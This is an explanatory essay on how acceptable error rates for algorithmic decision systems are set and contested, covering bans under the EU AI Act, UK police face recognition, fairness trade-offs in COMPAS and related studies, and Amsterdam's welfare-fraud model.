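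Supporters of this view can reply that if people's answers change, they should be asked again, with better questions. They can add that companies also change their minds about acceptable risk, so changing answers don't give companies a better claim to decide. This is fair, but an engineer still has to choose one threshold for the next release, and an average of answers to badly worded questions is a poor basis for that choice.

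### When the majority doesn't bear the errors

A majority can easily accept errors that affect other people. Black people made up 207 of the 3,920 respondents to the Home Office survey, or about 5%. Even if all of them had opposed face recognition, overall support could still have been close to 60%. Letting affected people decide therefore requires asking the groups with the highest error rates separately, rather than relying on a simple vote of the whole public, and giving their answers extra weight, perhaps even a veto.

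A veto also has problems. Black women are victims of crime too, and some want the police to find the suspect. They may disagree with each other as much as everyone else does, so somebody would have to decide who speaks for the group. A more modest rule would require the police to explain in writing why they overrode a group's objection, which would at least leave a record for a court to examine.

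Without such a rule, consultation may change nothing. Amsterdam trialled a welfare-fraud model despite objections from its own council of welfare clients. In March 2026 the ICO cited its survey in calling on police forces to test routinely for bias, but it didn't turn the public's demand for accuracy into a limit. The British government's plan for a law and an independent watchdog resembles what the Citizens' Biometrics Council asked for, but it came more than five years later, and the council may have had little influence on it.

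### Studies that would show how stable tolerance is

A useful study would ask the same users and affected people the same pairwise questions before a system arrives, a month later and after six months. To measure the effect of wording, researchers could tell half of the participants that the system is wrong 10% of the time and the other half that it is right 90% of the time. They could also plant known errors to distinguish people who tolerate errors from people who don't notice them. Finally, they could compare the limits users state with when they stop using the system, to see whether the stated limits predict when they stop.

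Surveys would need large samples of the affected groups. For example, a survey would need about 385 Black women, roughly nine times as many as the ICO survey had, to estimate the share who accept a given error rate to within five percentage points of the true share.

The results would show whether the answers can go into a specification. If people's cost ratio falls from 50 to 40, the decision threshold rises only from 2.0% to 2.4%, and a team can reasonably rely on the original answers. If the ratio falls from 50 to 5 once people have used the system, the threshold rises to 17%, and the original answers were of little use. Researchers could also give the answers to randomly chosen development teams and withhold them from others. If both groups then chose much the same thresholds, the consultation would have made no difference.

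## The view that some uses have no acceptable failure rate

Asking people which error rate they would accept presumes that the system should exist. Some critics reject that presumption for certain uses. They argue that negotiating a threshold skips the most important decision, which is whether the system should exist at all, and that a perfectly accurate system could still be wrong to use. Suppose software could predict without error which 16-year-olds would commit a burglary within five years if nobody intervened. Locking them all up now would prevent those burglaries, but it would also punish teenagers who had done nothing.

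### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimisation. These systems use machine learning to predict an individual's future, and somebody then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. The term covers a college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not a college that sets a fixed minimum test score or a police force that predicts which streets will have burglaries.

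They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They then examined eight that were widely used, had serious consequences and were documented well enough to assess. US courts use one of them, COMPAS, to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses another to choose which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The others predict job performance (HireVue), dropping out of college (Navigate), loan repayment (Upstart), suicide risk (Facebook), medical risk (ImpactPro) and life insurance risk (Velogica).

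Developers commonly sold these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that seven recurring flaws undermine those claims. (The last column of the table goes beyond their analysis.)

| Flaw | Example | Would perfect predictions remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail for defendants who seem likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely | No |
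| The data record a stand-in for what matters | ImpactPro predicts patients' costs, a poor guide to the needs of people with less access to care | No |
| The training data don't match the place of use | Some US courts used a pretrial tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data | Yes |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 | Yes |
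| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS had different false positive rates for Black and white defendants | Only the gap in errors |
| People cannot effectively contest a decision | Defendants could not correct the data that COMPAS used about them | Partly |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, giving them less reason to look after them | Not always |

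"Perfect" here means perfect at predicting the outcome recorded in the data, which may not be what a decision-maker needs to know. Suppose a university can tutor 100 students, and a perfect model identifies the 200 who will drop out. Of these, 150 are moving to another city and 50 are struggling with the work. If the university picks 100 of the 200 at random, it will tutor about 25 of the struggling students. A lecturer's list of 100 students with poor marks might include 40 of the struggling students, so using it would do more good, even though it is wrong about the other 60, who would have stayed anyway.

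Using arrests as a stand-in for crime can also hide errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood but a quarter in the second. A perfect predictor of arrest flags 100 people in the first and 50 in the second. Its error rate is zero when measured against arrests, but it misses half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and three-quarters in the second.

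Being able to contest a decision matters most when software makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud. Perfect predictions would leave no such mistakes to correct, but a defendant denied release could still reasonably demand an explanation.

### How far the argument reaches

Wang and colleagues checked all eight systems for all seven flaws and found some evidence in each of the 56 combinations. In 22 of them, earlier research had shown the flaw in that system. In the other 34, the evidence came from a similar system or from Wang and colleagues' own analysis. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool account for 12 of the 22.

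They attribute the thinner evidence on the other systems partly to companies' secrecy, which is plausible. But they recorded only whether a flaw was present, not how much damage it did, and the eight systems were not a random sample. The evidence justifies asking hard questions about another system, but it doesn't show that the system must fail.

Their conclusion allows for this because they would not ban such systems outright, but would presume each one illegitimate until its developer has justified it. They offer 27 questions for the developer to answer. They expect more justification from public bodies, and in cases where people have no alternative, the consequences are severe, or the system imposes a burden such as detention. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday would need little justification.

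They argue that accuracy, fairness and efficiency are only minimum conditions. A system that met all three could still be illegitimate, for example because it shifted authority from public representatives to a private company. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) similarly proposes questions about whether a predictive task is legitimate, for organisations to consider when deciding whether to build a tool. That is the right time to ask, because an organisation that has already paid for a system has a strong reason to find it legitimate.

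### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a few practices that "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values", according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They include certain kinds of social scoring, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV.

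Another ban covers predicting whether a person will commit a crime, but only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The law firm Freshfields describes the ban's aim as ensuring that people are judged on their actual behaviour, not on AI-generated predictions. *Red lines* also explains that software may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. According to Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, police may also use software to predict where crimes will happen, unless it indirectly profiles individuals.

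The word "solely" therefore limits the ban. A tool that predicts crime only from people's addresses and personality tests is illegal even if 99% of its flags are right. A tool that also considers past offences may well be lawful even if only 30% of its flags are right, provided that it meets the duties for high-risk systems. The ban reflects the critics' principle that accuracy cannot excuse some practices, but a developer may be able to avoid the ban by adding another kind of data.

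The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions based on purpose, not error rate. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The ban on inferring emotions applies only at work and in education, and exempts medical and safety uses.

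EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, criticises the Act for still allowing emotion recognition in policing and migration. It also objects that European companies may export systems they cannot sell at home. A practice that inherently violates fundamental rights would presumably violate them abroad too.

### A failure rate inside a ban

The 2026 amendments left the ban on crime prediction unchanged and added bans on AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

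An app intended to produce such images is illegal however well or badly it works. The provider of a general image generator, by contrast, may not want these images but cannot stop every one of them. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, selling such a generator is illegal if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the generator lacks reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

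So the ban still implies an acceptable failure rate. Suppose users ask an image generator 100,000 times a month to undress somebody in a photograph, and its safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts. The generator still produces 10 abusive images a month, and the regulation sets no number for deciding whether this is a sufficient reduction. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't cover the new bans.

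EDRi warns of the opposite error, that a ban drafted too broadly could encourage providers to block consensual adult material, sexual health information and legitimate research. A stricter filter usually stops more abusive images but also more lawful ones, so even a provider that considers the abusive output intolerable has to choose a threshold.

### The campaign to stop police face recognition

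In early 2026, while the British government was consulting on a law for police face recognition, civil liberties groups asked it for a ban. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* recommends prohibiting live face recognition, or at least adopting the EU's restrictions as a minimum. It argues that people in Britain shouldn't have to identify themselves to the police unless officers suspect them of something, but live cameras check everyone who walks past. The group also fears that people will stay away from protests if the police can identify them there.

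Better software would make both problems worse. A camera that recognised everyone would remove the partial anonymity that protesters have when recognition often fails.

Big Brother Watch also describes harms that accurate matching would not prevent. The group found that South Wales Police officers, who can scan faces with a mobile device, were almost four times as likely to scan non-white people as white people. Officers choose whom to scan, so a more accurate algorithm would not remove that disparity. In another case, a shop put a 62-year-old woman on a face recognition watchlist after wrongly accusing her of stealing paracetamol worth 39 pence. A correct match would still flag her for a theft she did not commit.

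Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for police to stop using biometric technologies immediately and argues that no legal framework could provide adequate safeguards. Statewatch, a civil liberties monitor, also warns Britain against copying the EU's rules, which it considers vague and easy to circumvent. At the very least, it wants the government to halt the rollout until auditors have thoroughly examined how police forces protect privacy and personal data.

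A halt of this kind is a more modest demand than a ban, because a good audit could end it. It makes sense as a fallback, but it is inconsistent with the claim that no safeguards could be enough. The plans the government announced in November 2026 would regulate police face recognition rather than ban it.

### What refusal gives up

The Metropolitan Police arrested more than 900 wanted people in a year with live face recognition. Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, argues that a ban would have prevented such arrests, and that bans also stop anyone from gathering the evidence needed to design good safeguards, including those against bias.

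The arrests matter to victims of crime, though the total doesn't show how many of the people arrested the police would have found anyway. The point about evidence is only partly right, because a ban on police use need not prevent tests with volunteers, which the National Physical Laboratory used to measure error rates. But researchers can hardly learn from volunteers how officers treat a real match, so a complete ban would leave that unknown.

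Refusing to use AI can also harm patients. A health service that rejected all AI would forgo benefits such as the extra cancers found in the Swedish screening trial. ImpactPro, one of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues examined, helps decide who enters a programme for high-risk patients. If a hospital dropped it without a replacement, some patients might miss care that even a flawed score would have brought them. Changing the system to predict illness instead of cost would probably serve them better than dropping it.

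Refusing to use software also leaves the decision to people, whose judgement Wang and colleagues describe as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. They answer that an institution could instead use simple published rules, hold a lottery among qualified applicants or, where possible, expand the service so that it turns fewer people away. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would fail to fix the flaws or would cause other serious harm.

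That concession matters for bail, where they admit a lottery may be unsuitable. A judge who detains a defendant for fear of another crime is also making a prediction, so anyone who objects to detaining people on the basis of predictions has to object to the judge's decision as well as the software's.

The comparison with human error is much weaker for live face recognition, because police officers could not check the identities of three million passers-by. Without the cameras, nearly all of those people would go unchecked, rather than being checked less accurately by officers.

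### When a strict limit works as a ban

Opponents of a system can sometimes stop it with a requirement it cannot meet. Suppose a law required police to prove, before using live cameras, that the false alert rate was below 1 in a million for every ethnic group. By the rule of three, they would need about three million independent scans from each group with no false alerts. No force could realistically do that with volunteers, so the requirement would keep the cameras off the streets. Gikay expects opponents to try this and warns against "unworkable standards" that would make the technology ineffective.

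Unlike a ban, a limit would allow a system that turned out to be good enough. That makes a limit preferable for people who object only to the errors, but it is a serious weakness for people who object to mass identification itself. The police are already replacing the algorithm behind their custody search with a less biased one, and live systems may improve too. If campaigners won a halt by pointing only to racial bias, they would have little ground for keeping it once the bias was gone.

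### Whether the harm lies in the errors or in the practice

The two sides can find out what they disagree about by asking whether they would accept the system if it never made a mistake. Many critics of fraud detection software probably would, if it used data the state was entitled to hold. Their dispute is about error rates, so better evidence could help settle it. Big Brother Watch would still oppose cameras that correctly identified everyone at a protest, so another accuracy test would not change its position.

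People disagree about whether a court may detain a defendant before trial for being dangerous. Those who think it may will want the prediction of danger to be as accurate as possible, while those who think that only a proven crime can justify locking a person up will reject the detention even if the prediction is certain to be right.

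## Whether error rates can be made equal across groups, and at what cost

A critic who objects to a system only because its errors fall mostly on one group might accept it if they fell evenly. A developer can usually equalise one error rate, but equalising every rate that people care about is mathematically impossible unless the predicted condition is equally common in every group or the system makes no mistakes. How much accuracy the developer loses by equalising one rate is an empirical question, and the answer varies widely between systems.

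### Five kinds of equality

Let *Y* be 1 for people who have the predicted condition and 0 for everyone else, let *D* be 1 for people the system flags and 0 for the rest, and let *S* be a person's score. P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0) is then the probability of a flag among people without the condition, which is the false positive rate. Each of the main criteria requires one quantity to be the same in every group:

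- Equal selection rates: P(*D* = 1), the share of the group that the system flags.
- Equal false positive rates: P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0).
- Equal false negative rates: P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1).
- Equal precision: P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1).
- Calibration: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*), the share of people with score *s* who have the condition, for every value of *s*.

Researchers often call equal selection rates "statistical parity" and equal precision "predictive parity". The American four-fifths rule is a loose form of statistical parity. A calibrated score can still have unequal precision across groups, because precision is an average over everyone above the threshold and one group may have more people with very high scores.

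### The COMPAS dispute

Theorists took a close interest in these criteria after a public argument in 2016 about COMPAS, the pretrial risk score. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the American news organisation obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests over the next two years. They counted a medium or high score as a flag. Their counts give these rates:

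| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black people nearly twice as often as white people. The vendor, equivant (then called Northpointe), objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates, and pointed out that precision was similar for both. The scores were also roughly calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found in the same county's data that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

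So the two sides had measured different things, and each had its own figures roughly right.

### Why the criteria conflict

With base rates this far apart, a system with equal precision was bound to have unequal error rates, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. The proof only requires counting. In a group of *n* people with base rate *p*, the system correctly flags *np* × (1 − FNR) people, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, so the number of false positives is

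*np* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − precision) / precision

Dividing by the *n*(1 − *p*) people who don't have the condition gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ unless neither group has any false positives.

Suppose a system has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants. In one group, 500 people will reoffend. The system flags 350 of them and wrongly flags 233 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 47%. In the other group, 300 people will reoffend. The system flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 20%.

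A better model might reduce the higher rate to 20% without missing more reoffenders. But a flag would then be right 78% of the time in one group and 60% of the time in the other, so a judge would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. If the software's precision and false negative rate had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

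*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. It considers three requirements: the scores are calibrated as probabilities in each group, people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

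A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people without the condition and *y* the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*

which rearranges to *p* / (1 − *p*) = *x* / (1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. The only way out is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means that every score is exactly right.

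Equal base rates don't guarantee a useful solution. Giving everybody the same score would satisfy all three conditions but wouldn't help a judge. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so a judge who estimated each defendant's risk without software would face the same conflict.

### What the theorems leave open

The conflict is mild when base rates are close. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that many models can meet seemingly incompatible criteria if a team tolerates small differences between groups. Suppose two groups have base rates of 45% and 40%, precision of 62% and 58%, and false negative rates of 32% and 28%. Their false positive rates are then 34% and 35%, so the groups differ by at most four percentage points on each of the three measures. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the same precision and false negative rates would give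 false positive rates of 42% and 22%. These results fit an approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which near-equality on every condition requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

The base rates may also be wrong. The COMPAS data record arrests, and if police watch one group more closely, its measured base rate will be too high. Two groups that reoffend equally often would then seem to have different base rates, and a developer would be wrong to blame the resulting gap in error rates on mathematics. *ProPublica's* dataset also contained too large a share of reoffenders, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), which puts the overall reoffending rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. Correcting this changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

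The theorems also do not show which criterion to choose, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation. The system's purpose offers some guidance. False positives are usually the more serious concern when a flag leads to punishment, and false negatives when it leads to help.

Calibration is not enough by itself. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe how a developer could use it to hide deliberate discrimination. In their example, 20% of each group reoffends and the court detains anyone scored above 30%. The developer uses information about individual Black defendants to score them at 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores such information for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones.

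### Evidence that equality is expensive

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated what would be lost by requiring equality between groups, using records of 3,377 Broward County defendants. They trained their own model to predict violent reoffending, without using race, and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants. If the court detained the riskiest 30%, applying the same threshold to everyone, it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

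They then gave each group its own threshold, chosen to satisfy a fairness criterion while still detaining 30% overall:

| Criterion | Detainees whom a single threshold would have released | Extra violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

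Making detention rates equal across groups would mean detaining about 51 more lower-risk people for every 1,000 defendants and releasing the same number of higher-risk people. This would seriously harm both victims and the people detained.

The estimate comes from one county, and it compares each rule with the safest use of the model rather than with judges' existing decisions. If a court's judges had been predicting badly, it could adopt the 9% rule and still have less violent crime than before. The calculation also holds the model and the number of detainees fixed. Better data could reduce the added violent crime, as could services that help released defendants stay out of trouble, an option the researchers mention.

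More recently, *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) also reports a loss of accuracy in experiments on four standard datasets, including COMPAS. As the researchers gradually increased the weight on fairness during training, accuracy stayed fairly stable at small and moderate weights and fell visibly at higher ones. A team that only wants to halve a gap in error rates may therefore lose much less than half the accuracy it would lose by closing the gap.

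### Evidence that it can be almost free

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or places:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
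- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in San Salvador
- advice for 1,000 school crowdfunding appeals at risk of failing

The first three were real projects with government agencies, and the researchers built the fourth from public data. Before any adjustment, the models served some groups much better than others. In Kansas, recall was typically at least 40% higher for white people than for Black people, so a white person who was going to return to jail was more likely to get an offer of help.

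The researchers set a separate threshold for each group to make recall equal while keeping the list the same length, then tested the thresholds on later data. In all four programmes, precision changed by less than one percentage point, which is fewer than five people on the Kansas list of 500.

This doesn't contradict the Broward County result, because the decisions are so different. The San Salvador programme selects about 3% of students, while the simulated court detained 30% of defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that error rates are easier to equalise when the list is short, because many people in need fall just below the high threshold and a programme can swap one for another with little loss. They expect larger trade-offs where resources are less scarce, or where the data predict much better for one group than for another. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since precision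 also held steady when they tried different lengths for the Kansas list.

### Systems with room to improve

A badly designed system can become both fairer and more accurate. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a commercial risk score that a hospital used to enrol the top 3% of patients in a care programme. The score predicted how much patients' care would cost, and Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to be enrolled. Enrolled Black patients had an average of about 6.5 active chronic illnesses in the following year, compared with 5.1 for enrolled white patients.

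Training models to predict illness instead raised the averages to about 7.6 and 7.4. The programme would have reached sicker patients of both races, and most of the gap would have disappeared. A statistical test supported a 64% reduction in the disparity with no loss of accuracy for either group.

Property tax is another example, on a much larger scale. US assessors often have little data about each house, so they tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, and owners of cheap homes pay more than their share. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, used records of 26 million sales to simulate better assessments. Adding more facts about each property significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. Adding neighbourhood census data to existing assessments improved both in 229 of the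 238 counties with significant changes.

These results don't carry over directly to a court or a fraud office. In property tax, fairness means that the tax is proportional to a home's value, so a perfectly accurate assessment is automatically fair. Smith and colleagues also caution that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work close to the best attainable accuracy. Even in property tax, greater accuracy can make the system less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth, so successful appeals corrected real errors mostly for owners of expensive homes.

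Results varied most in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), which applied one method of setting group thresholds to data on subjects including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Where the groups' selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, the method reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases. Where they had differed by less than five points, it widened the gap in three of four. Applying a correction routinely is therefore risky when a system hardly needs one.

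### Levelling down

A developer can always equalise error rates between two groups by treating the better-served group worse, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes as levelling down. Suppose software finds 90% of tumours in men and 80% in women. If the developer makes it ignore one in nine of the tumours it finds in men, it will find 80% in both groups. For every 1,000 men with cancer, another 100 will go undiagnosed, with no improvement in detection for women.

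A loss to the better-served group isn't levelling down if someone else gains, as when the Kansas programme moves a place from a white person to a Black person with the same need. Standard methods for reducing bias often have this effect. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that, depending on the method, they substantially raised the selection rate of the disadvantaged group in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks and substantially lowered that of the privileged group in 31.3% to 62.5%. Those ranges alone don't show how often one group's gain came from the other's loss.

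Meta's advertising system shows how levelling down can happen under a legal settlement. The settlement required Meta to reduce measured differences in which groups saw ads for opportunities, but it didn't require the total number of views to stay up. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Meta's changes reduced the differences but also made the ads more expensive, so fewer people saw them.

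A rule that limits only the gap between groups' error rates can be met by raising the lower rate. A fraud office whose software wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in one group and 8% in another could comply by wrongly flagging 8% in both. Setting a maximum rate below 8% for every group would prevent this.

If a company can't sell its cancer software until it works as well for women as for men, the company has a strong reason to improve it for women. This is the one respectable argument for levelling down, but it supports delaying a release, not putting a deliberately worse version into hospitals.

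### Measuring the cost for one system

None of these studies can show how much performance a new system would lose by making error rates equal, because that depends on its data, its base rates and how many people it selects. The developer has to build several candidate systems and compare their performance and their group error gaps on the same data. The candidates that no other candidate beats on both counts form what economists call a Pareto frontier. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) analyses this frontier for yes-or-no decisions. If the current system is not on the frontier, the developer can reduce the gap without losing performance. If it is, any further reduction lowers performance, and the frontier shows by how much.

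Finding the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates can be fairly simple. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compared more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks and found that adjusting the most accurate model after training could achieve all of them. This usually means giving each group its own threshold, which may be illegal in some uses, such as hiring in the United States.

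A developer can compare models that apply one threshold to everybody. Retraining a model from a different random starting point can change its disparity while leaving its accuracy about the same, so *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) concludes that reducing disparity doesn't always require giving up accuracy. But on credit and housing data, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) found that after about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. A developer who still has a large gap by then should probably spend the money on better data.

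Some American lenders already search much more widely. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few people described building thousands of candidate models with different designs and picking the fairest of those within 1–2% of the best performance. Setting that margin means judging how much performance to give up for fairness.

Anyone who compares thousands of models will find some that look fair by luck. The remedy is to choose a model on one part of the data and measure its fairness on another. Even then, an analyst could keep redividing the data until the result looked good. With ten independent attempts at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false success is 40%. Auerbach and colleagues recommend dividing the data several times and reporting the median result, which is much harder to manipulate. Small groups need particular care. In Narla's tests, the method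 at first failed to reduce a large gap in five cases, but it reduced the gap in all five after either setting a minimum group size or choosing the thresholds on separate data.

The result also depends on what the developer means by accuracy. When Auerbach and colleagues redefined accuracy for the hospital as finding patients with high costs, their test was inconclusive. The hospital has to decide whether to find the sickest patients or the most expensive ones before anyone can work out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by being fairer.

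## Whether a failure rate measured before release holds in use

Nearly every view of acceptable failure relies on test results, but people are affected by the system's failure rate in use. If a system misses 5% of cases in testing and 15% in use, the calculation of the harm from its errors is wrong, and it may no longer outperform human experts. Patients who accepted a 5% miss rate did not agree to 15%. Error rates can also differ between groups in use even when testing found no difference. The problem matters to everyone except people who reject a use at any error rate.

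The failure rate in use can differ from the rate measured before release for several reasons. The system may receive worse inputs than it did in the test, such as blurred photographs. Users may apply it to people unlike those in the test, among whom the condition it detects is rarer or looks different. People may also change their behaviour once the system is in use, for example if staff check less carefully or applicants learn what triggers a flag. Finally, the test's answer key may be unreliable, which would make the measured rate doubtful from the start.

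Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is a well-known early case of bad inputs. Beede and colleagues (2020) followed its introduction in Thai clinics and found that the software rejected about a fifth of the images because their quality was too low. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly.

Rejecting poor photographs was safer than guessing at a result, but a test that uses only good photographs leaves out the patients whose images are rejected. Suppose the software finds 90% of disease in usable images, 80% of patients have a usable image, and sick patients are as likely as anyone else to have one. The software then finds 72% of the disease at the first visit (0.9 × 0.8). Finding disease in the patients with rejected images depends on whether they go on to see a specialist.

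### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to find such problems in advance. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were already making that choice, and more than half of the investigations they opened found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigations burden even the applicants they clear, because officials can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted fewer investigations and wanted a larger share of them to find real errors.

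The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Any application scoring above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these rates for the original version:

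| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who needed no investigation, the difference was 70%. However, a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. People with a non-Western nationality fared worst, with almost twice the rate of wrong flags of people with a Western one. Men also had a higher rate than women. Caseworkers had the opposite biases, against women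 and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to the rest. It did the reverse for cases that hadn't deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between traits common among migrants and a need for investigation.

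The correction seemed to work, because in a new test Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. The city wrote in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model was better than staff at picking cases and treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened a gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

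The Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded officials in 2021 to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. The council considered it disproportionate to score everybody when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

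In the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 live applications, and its bias changed direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

The accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model. Pulitzer Center says they did, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Without a parallel review, it is hard to tell whether the model got worse or the applications changed.

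The mix of cases in the training data could explain the extra investigations. More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. If 7% of applications deserved investigation and the scores were calibrated to evenly split training data, Elkan's correction for a change in base rate turns a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. The model would then have flagged many people who were very unlikely to have done anything wrong, which a higher threshold could have fixed.

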